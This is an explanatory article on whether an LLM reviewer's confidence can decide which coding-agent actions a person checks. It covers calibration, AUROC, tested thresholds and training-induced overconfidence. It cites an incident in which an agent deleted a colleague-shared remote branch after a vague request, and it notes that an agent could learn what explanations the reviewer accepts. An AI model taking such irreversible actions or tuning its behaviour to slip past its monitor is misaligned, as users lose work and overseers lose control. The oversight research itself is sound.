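# Can an LLM Reviewer's Confidence Decide Which Agent Actions a Human Must Check?

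## How a reviewer's confidence can send an action to a person

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Coding agents at first asked their user before any step that could do damage. People who get many such requests soon approve them without reading them, so developers now often have a second language model, the reviewer, check actions before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a reviewer by default on most individual and team plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. OpenAI added a similar reviewer to its agent Codex in April 2026.

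An LLM reviewer decides nearly all the actions it sees without a person. Some of its verdicts will be wrong, and a person has time to check only a few. Using the reviewer's confidence to choose which ones takes little extra effort. Low-confidence verdicts go to a person, and the rest stand. Whether this works depends on what the confidence number measures and how well it tracks the reviewer's mistakes.

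### One action through the pipeline

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches are on the user's own machine, and remote ones are on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its reviewer to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

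Suppose the reviewer returns a confidence with each verdict, and the operator has set a threshold of 0.90, below which an action goes to a person. The reviewer reads the request and the proposed command and returns "allow, 0.92". Because 0.92 is above the threshold, the software runs the command, which deletes the remote branches without a person having checked it. If the reviewer had returned "allow, 0.85", the software would have paused the agent and shown the command to the user, who could have said that they meant only the local branches.

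The deletion is a false approval, meaning a harmful action that the reviewer allows. It is also a confident error, meaning a wrong verdict that nobody checks because the reviewer's confidence is above the threshold.

A confident "block" bypasses the person too. If the reviewer had returned "block, 0.97", the software would have refused the command and told the agent, and the user might not have heard about it. Deployed reviewers already handle refusals this way, without any confidence threshold. In Claude Code, a denial goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path, and the system turns to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex reviewer, describes a similar rule, under which the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human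 oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot from inside OpenAI in which the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions it received and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent carried on by another route, and after three it stopped and asked the user. The person checks neither a confident block nor a confident approval, though a wrong block usually does less harm, because the agent only has to retry and the branches survive.

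### Three probabilities that one number can stand for

The 0.92 in the example could be a statement about the action, about the verdict or about the user.

The probability that an action is harmful is different from the probability that the reviewer's verdict on it is right. Suppose the reviewer gives the deletion an 8% chance of being harmful. If "allow" is the right verdict exactly when an action is harmless, then "allow" has a 92% chance of being right. For an action with a 97% chance of harm, the natural verdict is "block", which has a 97% chance of being right. Confidence in the verdict is therefore high when the risk is very low or very high, and lowest when harm is as likely as not. A rule that escalates low-confidence verdicts sends people the ambiguous actions. To send them the dangerous actions, including those the reviewer has no doubt about, the rule has to escalate when the probability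 of harm is high.

An early version of the Codex reviewer used a risk threshold. In the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the reviewer returns a risk score from 0 to 100, and the software approves actions that score below 80 and no others, regardless of how sure the reviewer is of the score.

Even a correct probability of harm is not enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for a reviewer of code patches, which is to reject a patch when its probability of failure is at least the loss from a wrong rejection divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors. If the losses are equal, the cut-off is 0.50. It falls to 1/11, or about 0.091, if a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, and to about 0.048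 if it is twenty times as bad. The branch deletion, with an 8% probability of harm, would therefore be approved at ten to one and rejected at twenty to one.

When an operator writes costs into a reviewer's prompt, the failure probability it reports may reflect those costs as well as the evidence. Kudum and colleagues gave four reviewers the same patches and evidence under different cost instructions. When the cost ratio went from one-to-one to ten-to-one, the reported probabilities shifted by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of that shift was noise, since the probabilities also changed when the same prompt was repeated. The shift beyond that noise was 2 to 7 points, and was clear for three of the four reviewers. In one set of cases, the Mistral model gave the cut-off printed in the prompt as its probability 37 times out of 80, and never did so when the prompt omitted that value.

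The probability that a person would disagree with the verdict is a separate quantity. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) defines confidence as the chance that human annotators agree with a model's judgment. In its tasks, the model judges which of two texts is better, and the majority of annotators is the standard of correctness, so a judgment is wrong whenever most annotators disagree with it. For an action with consequences, a person can disagree with a correct verdict or agree with a wrong one. A user who does not know the difference between local and remote branches might approve the deletion even though it is harmful, and another might object to a harmless command out of habit.

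In what follows, confidence means the probability that the verdict is right, except where a source measures something else.

### Stated and token-probability confidence

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the reviewer writes in its answer. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had models write an explanation, then a verdict, then a confidence score. The method needs only text output, so it works with any model. But the model produces a score such as 0.92 in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing in that process ties the score to how often such verdicts are right.

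Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns before it writes its verdict. A language model gives a score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. At the point where the verdict belongs, an operator can read the probability of each possible verdict as well as the one the model wrote. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability of all tokens that express a "yes" and divides it by the total for "yes" and "no" together. In the branch example, if tokens such as "allow" and "Allow" hold 0.828 of the probability, their "block" counterparts 0.072, and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.10, the confidence in "allow" is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.072) = 0.92. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) point out in *VERDI* that not every provider exposes these probabilities. The two kinds of confidence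 can also differ widely for the same verdict.

### How to measure whether confidence is any good

A reviewer's confidence is calibrated if it matches the reviewer's accuracy at every confidence level. If a reviewer gives 200 verdicts with a confidence of 0.90, 180 of them must be right for the reviewer to be calibrated at that level. If only 150 are right, the reviewer is overconfident at that level.

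Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a single number. The analyst sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts. Suppose that 60 of 100 verdicts have a confidence of 0.95 and 51 of these are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.70 and 30 are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. An ECE of zero is perfect, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat anything above 0.10 as poor in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, on twelve benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 on users' prompts and 0.114 on models' responses. Several of the guards made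 most of their predictions with a confidence between 0.90 and 1.00, so a threshold of 0.90 would have sent only a minority of their cases to a person.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right verdict at 0.90 adds (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, a wrong verdict at 0.90 adds 0.81, and a wrong one at 0.60 adds 0.36. The score for those three verdicts is 1.18 / 3, or about 0.39. Lower is better, and squaring makes confident errors raise the score disproportionately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) restates an old decomposition of the score into a part that reflects calibration, a part that rewards telling easy cases from hard ones, and a part fixed by the overall rate of correct answers. Two reviewers can therefore have the same Brier score for different reasons.

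AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. Suppose the correct verdicts have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the wrong ones 0.85 and 0.60. The correct verdict has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.80 against 0.85), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Papers on safety classifiers often report a different AUROC, which measures how well the classifier tells harmful items from harmless ones. A reviewer can do that well even if its confidence doesn't separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

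Once a confidence threshold is set, coverage is the share of items settled without escalation, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. If the threshold is 0.90, 800 of 1,000 verdicts reach it, and 24 of those 800 are wrong, then coverage is 80%, selective risk is 3%, and a person has the other 200 actions to check. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. But selective risk falls only if errors become rarer as confidence rises, and Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this may not happen in practice.

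Selective risk also counts needless blocks and false approvals together. When harmful actions are rare, it can be very low even though the reviewer allows most of them. If the 800 settled actions include 10 harmful ones, and the reviewer allows 8 of those but judges every other action correctly, selective risk is 1%. For this reason, some evaluations count confident errors directly. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the share of all examples that a guard model misclassifies with confidence above 90%, and finds that Qwen3Guard does comparatively badly on this measure despite being among the strongest guards at classification.

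### Calibration and ranking come apart

A reviewer can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, two hypothetical reviewers might both be right 90% of the time. Reviewer A gives a confidence of 0.90 for every verdict, while Reviewer B gives 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right / when wrong | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.95 |
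| ECE | 0 | 0.104 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0903 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.90: coverage, selective risk | 100%, 10% | 100%, 10% |
| Threshold 0.97: coverage, selective risk | 0%, nothing settled | 90%, 0% |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated but useless for triage, because any threshold either lets all of its verdicts stand or sends all of them to a person. Reviewer B is miscalibrated, since its verdicts at 0.95 are never right, yet a threshold of 0.97 sends all of its mistakes, and only its mistakes, to a person. The two reviewers have nearly the same Brier score. B's ECE depends on the choice of bins. It is 0.104 when the two confidence levels fall in separate bins and 0.086 when a single bin covers 0.90 to 1.00.

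In the table, Reviewer B does exactly as badly as Reviewer A at the 0.90 threshold from the branch example, because B's wrong verdicts exceed the threshold along with its right ones. Perfect ranking helps only if the operator knows where to set the threshold, which requires a set of past verdicts that someone has checked.

Real reviewers can be almost as bad as A at separating their errors from their correct judgments. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide which of two search results was more relevant. One Llama model got about 85% of its untied comparisons right, but its average confidence was 0.981 when it was right and 0.978 when it was wrong. Jung and colleagues compared two measures of GPT-4-turbo's confidence as it judged pairs of chatbot answers. Its token-probability confidence and its stated confidence had nearly the same calibration error (ECE), 0.217 and 0.215,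 but token probability separated errors better, with an AUROC of 0.642 versus 0.550.

A simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, shows how much ranking matters for the human workload. They modelled a system that answers factual questions with well-calibrated confidence, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the system had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on such questions, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. In a review pipeline, the withheld correct answers would be sound verdicts that a person has to check anyway. The exact percentages will differ for reviewers of agent actions, which start from other error rates.

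*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues instead that ranking is less useful than calibration for deployment, because ranking alone doesn't give the numbers a meaning. That is right when someone uses the number as a rate, as in the cost rule of Kudum and colleagues. If Reviewer B wrongly allows an action at 0.95, the rule puts the chance of harm at 0.05, below the ten-to-one cut-off of 0.091, and the action runs. But an operator who sets the threshold from checked verdicts needs only the order of the scores. Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking. Checked verdicts would show that B is wrong when it reports 0.95, and a conversion table could correct that score. No conversion table can separate Reviewer A's identical scores, and more generally, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes that a recalibration that preserves the order of the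 scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

### Three views

Researchers draw three different conclusions about whether a reviewer's confidence can be used to choose which actions a person must see. Jung and colleagues and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) conclude that a tested threshold is enough. Both set the threshold on cases that people have labelled, so that, with high probability, the error rate among verdicts that aren't escalated stays below a chosen limit. A second view is that confidence fails to flag the errors that matter, because a reviewer can be as sure of a bad verdict as of a good one. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) reports an experiment in which escalating on low stated confidence was indistinguishable from escalating at random. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on the intervention value instead of confidence, which is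 how much better the expected outcome is if someone steps in than if the agent continues.

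## The case that a tested threshold on confidence is enough

The first argument for a tested threshold is that an operator with checked verdicts needs only the order of the scores, not calibrated probabilities. After people check several hundred past verdicts, the operator can count the mistakes above each possible threshold to estimate the risk of leaving verdicts above it unchecked. If higher scores don't go with fewer mistakes, the operator will see that in the counts and find no threshold worth using.

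### When a check is worth its cost

How sure a reviewer must be depends on what a check costs and what it saves. Let c be the cost of having a person review a verdict, L the cost of an error that nobody reviews, and p the probability that the verdict is right. Letting the verdict stand costs (1 − p)L on average. Reviewing it costs c, provided the person catches the error if there is one. The verdict should therefore stand when

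(1 − p)L ≤ c, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c/L.

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If a review takes 2 minutes and an unreviewed error takes 100 minutes to repair, the threshold is 1 − 2/100 = 0.98. The "allow, 0.92" verdict on the branch deletion has an expected loss of 0.08 × 100 = 8 minutes, four times as long as a review, so it goes to a person. At 0.99 the expected loss is 1 minute, which is less time than the review would take, so no review is needed. The threshold is lower when the person is less reliable. Someone who catches only half of the errors saves half as much repair time, so the threshold drops to 0.96.

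*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a review cost that varies from item to item. With the same 100-minute loss, the threshold is about 0.998 for a command that takes ten seconds to read and 0.80 for a patch that takes 20 minutes. The loss can also vary. If a wrong "allow" loses 100 minutes and a wrong "block" loses 10, a 2-minute review gives thresholds of 0.98 for "allow" and 0.80 for "block".

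All of this assumes that p is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that p can't be known exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors. Suppose a reviewer's verdicts at a confidence of 0.99 are right only 90% of the time. Those verdicts still clear the 0.98 threshold, but the expected loss is 10 minutes per verdict instead of the 1 minute that the score implies.

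The costs can be as hard to estimate as the probabilities. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ask the reader to assign a cost to disengaging a car's autopilot. An operator who can't name costs can often still name an acceptable error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares Chow's model with two others: the first caps the error rate and settles as many cases as possible under that cap, and the second fixes the coverage and minimizes the error rate. The second model fits a team that can check fifty actions a day. The guarantees for LLM judges cap the error rate, as in the first model.

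### Trading coverage for fewer errors

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a classifier paired with a function that decides which inputs the classifier answers. They consider the curve of error rate against coverage, which is the share of inputs answered. At full coverage, the classifier has its ordinary error rate. At the other end of the curve, it makes no errors and answers as many inputs as it still can, which may be none. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener found data on which any method that guarantees zero errors must reject every input, even though the labels contain no noise. An operator who insists on a very low error rate may therefore have to send almost everything to a person.

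Geifman and El-Yaniv turned the trade-off into a procedure for neural networks. The operator chooses a limit on the error rate and a small probability δ that the limit may fail. The algorithm sorts labelled examples by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate above it. If the bound is under the limit, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. The procedure treats the scores purely as a ranking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. With about 5,000 labelled images and δ = 0.001, the procedure gave these results on new images:

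| Limit on error rate | Error rate on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |

Withholding about a fifth of the answers removed most of the errors, because this network tended to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a real system falls short of a perfect ranking like that of the hypothetical Reviewer B. It traces the shortfall to five sources: noise in the labels, the limits of the model, ranking errors, chance variation in a finite sample, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. A better confidence score can reduce the ranking errors.

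### Testing the threshold of an LLM judge

Jung and colleagues, whose judges compare pairs of texts, built both a better score and a test for the threshold.

The confidence score, called simulated annotators, comes from prompting the judge five times. Each prompt contains five comparisons with the choices that one human annotator made, and the judge predicts that annotator's choice on the new pair. The judge's probabilities for each answer are averaged over the five prompts, and the higher average is the confidence. Disagreement among the simulated annotators moves it towards one half. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this method raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.642 with a single token probability to 0.723 and more than halved its calibration error, to 0.095.

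It is unclear how much of that comes from imitating particular people. When Jung and colleagues put random choices in the examples, the AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.705, so varied prompts and averaging may account for most of the gain there. On summaries of online posts, random choices gave 0.734, barely above the 0.731 from a single token probability, while real choices gave 0.755.

The test begins with two numbers. The limit α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people among the cases the judge settles, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Suppose an operator sets both to 0.10 and people have checked 500 verdicts, with these (invented) results:

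| Threshold | Verdicts at or above it | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | passes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | passes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | fails |

The upper bound of 8.8% allows for chance. If the true error rate above the 0.95 threshold were higher than that, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer errors less than one time in ten. The search starts at the strictest threshold, moves down, and stops at the first failure, so it selects 0.95, which has a coverage of 40%. The 0.90 threshold fails even though its observed error rate is under the limit, because a reviewer that is wrong 11% of the time could easily make only 27 errors in 300 by chance.

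An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one may pick one that did well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv compensate by dividing δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, among the thresholds they try, which makes each test harder to pass. Jung and colleagues avoid the division with fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a preset order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit α only if it first passes the test at the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled cases, the judge agrees with people on at least 1 − α of the cases it settles.

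Jung and colleagues pass a case below the threshold to a stronger model, in a cascade that runs from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. They give each judge its own threshold and test it only on the labelled cases that the earlier judges left open. Each test has at most a δ/3 chance of failing, so the three chances add up to at most δ and the limit holds for the cascade as a whole. In a review pipeline, only the cases that all three judges leave open would go to a person.

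They tested the cascade on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users chose between two chatbots' answers. They drew 500 labelled cases at random, set the thresholds for an agreement target of 85% with δ = 0.10, and measured the outcome on the remaining cases. They repeated this 1,000 times.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
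| GPT-4-turbo, threshold 0.85 taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold chosen by observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Tested cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

In the second row, an operator reads a confidence of 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right. The resulting threshold withholds less than 5% of the cases and almost never meets the target. Choosing the threshold by observed error rate meets the target about half the time, as expected from a method that leaves no margin for chance. The tested cascade meets it about as often as δ specifies.

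GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the cascade's decisions, but the cascade still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case, because it used five prompts per judge. With a single simulated annotator, the cascade cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4-turbo, and coverage fell only to 60.9%. Most of the benefit on this dataset therefore came from testing the threshold and cascading the judges.

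### A looser guarantee with higher coverage

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses one source of confident errors. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, which can give them high confidence in a bad choice. SCOPE presents each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.95 when A comes first, but only 0.35 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, which indicates much more doubt than the first result alone. SCOPE then converts the average into entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 0.5 and falls steadily on either side, so the conversion doesn't change how cases rank.

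SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that satisfies (W + 1)/A ≤ α, where A is the number of labelled verdicts accepted and W is the number of those that are wrong. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next, unseen case is wrong. In the invented example above, the threshold of 0.90 now passes because 28/300 is 9.3%, and coverage rises from 40% to 60%.

SCOPE's higher coverage comes with a weaker guarantee. Its limit holds on average over all the labelled sets the operator might have drawn, so any one set can produce a threshold that breaks the limit. Jung and colleagues' limit, with δ = 0.10, holds for at least 90% of labelled sets. An operator who sets a threshold once and relies on it for months has only one labelled set, so the stricter guarantee suits that situation better.

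With α = 0.10, Badshah and colleagues measured average error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% among accepted judgments, for four judges on three benchmarks. Coverage ranged from 24.6% to 98.3%. The judge with the highest coverage was wrong only 12% of the time before any judgments were withheld, so it needed to withhold few. At α = 0.05, coverage on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, was only 1.8% for the smallest judge and 7.2% for the largest, Llama-3.1-70B.

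SCOPE often settled more cases than a baseline that chose its threshold by observed error rate, in one case 2.4 times as many. But the baseline used token probabilities from only one order of the two answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of the better score with that of the threshold rule. It is also unclear how the two-order method would apply to a reviewer that must allow or block a single action, since there is no second answer to swap. An operator could reverse the order of the two verdicts in the prompt, but Badshah and colleagues tested only pairs and left judgments of single items to future work.

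### When there are more than two options

Some reviewers may choose among more than two options, such as several proposed actions, or "allow", "block", "run in a sandbox" and "ask the user". *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that picked the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. With more answers, the probability is spread more thinly, and higher confidence becomes a less reliable sign of higher agreement. The paper compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B judging summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20, where random ordering would give about 50%.

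Their remedy has two stages. The first produces a shortlist by conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to build sets of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. For each labelled case, they record where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. With 99 labelled cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, they sort those ranks and take the 90th smallest. If that rank is 3, every future shortlist contains the judge's top three answers, and the preferred answer is missing at most 10% of the time. The second stage measures how far the judge's choice leads the runner-up on the shortlist and tests a threshold on that lead by fixed-sequence testing. With a 10% limit in each stage, the combined agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

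Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the shortlist does not miss the preferred answer more often when the judge has a clear lead. Li and colleagues found support for this in their data, but the method does not guarantee it.

With ten candidates and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the best version of the method settled 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset, and reached the 81% agreement target in at least 95% of random splits. A single threshold on the same kind of score settled 50% to 58% and reached the target in 72% to 79% of splits. The single threshold's success rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. On one dataset its agreement averaged 86%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across splits. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a spread that small means fewer than one split in ten can fall below 81%, yet the reported failure rate is about one in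 five. Fixed-sequence testing also stays valid when confidence ranks cases badly, because the search then stops early and settles fewer of them. The claim that a single tested threshold fails with many options is therefore weaker than the success rates suggest.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees are theorems, so they apply only when their assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the future ones behave as if chance alone had decided which cases went into which group. An operator who labels last month's actions and then gives the agent a new tool breaks this assumption. An agent that learns what kind of explanation the reviewer accepts also breaks it.

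A tested threshold may still work after small changes in the data. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. At targets from 75% to 90%, the cascade still met the target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. The change was mild because both groups contained ordinary chatbot answers to ordinary users, so the result offers little reassurance about a reviewer that faces a new kind of attack.

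The guarantees also measure correctness against human labels. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons where the cascade gave a verdict, and 81.5% did where it abstained. This supports the method, because the cascade abstained on comparisons that people also found harder, but it also means the labels are least dependable on doubtful cases. If a labeller wrongly marks the remote-branch deletion as harmless, a false approval enters the test set as a correct verdict, biasing the test towards a threshold that lets such deletions through.

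Finally, the limit applies to the average over accepted cases. If harmful actions are rare, this average, like any selective risk, can stay low even when the reviewer allows most of them. Deleting a production database also counts the same under the limit as deleting a test file.

A supporter of tested thresholds can reply that the operator chose the wrong quantity to limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener define risk for any loss between 0 and 1, so an operator can assign a loss of 1 to a false approval and a small loss to a needless block. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes a separate threshold for each class, which for a reviewer would mean one for "allow" and another for "block". An operator can also collect actions known to be harmful and test what share of them the reviewer allows with confidence above the threshold. The same kind of test works with all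 three approaches, but they need labelled examples of serious harm, which are much scarcer than labelled examples of routine work.

### What weak confidence costs

A valid guarantee can still be of little use if it leaves most of the work to people. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured how much work is left to people when the guarantee is based on a model's stated confidence. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Shen used 200 labelled questions from each set to look for a threshold that would keep the error rate under a chosen limit with 95% confidence.

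Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold with a limit of 20%, and none had one with a limit of 10%.

| Model and question set | Error rate with no threshold | Coverage at the 20% limit | Error rate among settled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

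On ARC-Challenge, the two models' error rates were already well under 20%, and the threshold changed almost nothing. It substantially reduced errors only on TruthfulQA, where it cut the error rate by about a third. To do so, the system had to withhold 56.4% of the answers, and these figures imply that nearly three quarters of those were right. The AUROC in this case was 0.629, and no combination exceeded 0.66.

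Recalibrating the scores would not have helped, since Shen proves that a correction that preserves their order does not change which pairs of coverage and error rate are achievable. In an extreme example, Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of ARC-Challenge questions, about the same as guessing, but its stated confidence was high throughout. Fitting a simple curve to the labelled answers cut its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, so it remained close to the hypothetical Reviewer A.

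The refusals also had causes other than weak confidence. Qwen2.5-14B got fewer than 10% of ARC-Challenge questions wrong without any threshold, but 200 labelled questions were too few to establish this with the required certainty. The models were also small, and they were answering questions rather than reviewing actions. A stronger reviewer could do better on accuracy and ranking.

The best argument for testing a threshold is that the test can refuse to approve one, which Shen regards as the right outcome when the evidence is too weak. An untested threshold of 0.90 on Gemma3-1B's original scores would have let through answers that were mostly wrong. The test found no acceptable threshold for that model, so a person would have had to check everything. As long as future cases resemble the labelled ones, uninformative confidence gives people more to check but does not raise the error rate above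 the limit.

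## The case that confidence fails on the errors that matter most

A tested threshold limits how many wrong verdicts go unchecked, but not how bad those verdicts are. Sceptics argue that the worst errors will be among the ones the reviewer is sure of. They note that a stated confidence is text the model generates, so it may not match the model's accuracy, and training can push it higher. Even if the triage handles everything else well, a few confident errors can defeat its purpose.

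### A number that the model writes

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The gap between the models' stated confidence and their true chance of being right depended on difficulty. In one set of questions, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, then gave the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. The models stated 34.2% on average for a margin of one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of twenty years, when the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the true probability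 did.

That pattern hurts calibration more than triage, because the harder questions still got lower numbers and a threshold could have picked them out. Rounding is a bigger problem for triage. On these questions, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. If a reviewer rounds in the same way, an operator with time for fifty checks may find four hundred verdicts tied at 0.95 and have no way to choose among them. Models that reason at length before answering rounded only 61.1% of the time, and their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, against 0.48 for the chat models. So the first step of the sceptics' argument is weaker for these newer models, at least on questions whose difficulty is this easy to see.

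In another of the six sets, the models rated answers that someone else had supplied, which is closer to a reviewer's job. About 52% of the answers were correct, but the models' average confidence that an answer was correct was higher than that, so they leaned towards accepting false ones.

### How training pushes confidence up

Developers often train a language model on human preferences by building a reward model, which predicts which answers people will like, and then training the language model to score well on it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad. After preference training, language models mostly gave confidence scores near the top of the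 scale, while earlier versions of the same models had used a wider range.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found similar treatment of expressed doubt. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. The human raters showed no preference for certainty but marked down doubt.

A newer kind of training rewards a model only when its final answer to a maths or coding problem passes an automatic check. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence is therefore penalized no more than one given with 0.55. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and found that its average confidence on competition maths rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as calibration error in the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They explain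 that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response, which is slightly overstated because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns just as much. Still, the reward never penalizes certainty, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that developers have to train for calibration separately.

Training a model to be an assistant can also make its token probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the calibration error of the answer probabilities by 13.1 points.

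Training also damages the order of the confidence scores, which a tested threshold depends on. Leng and colleagues found that standard preference training lowered AUROC, a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that correctness-only training also makes this ranking worse.

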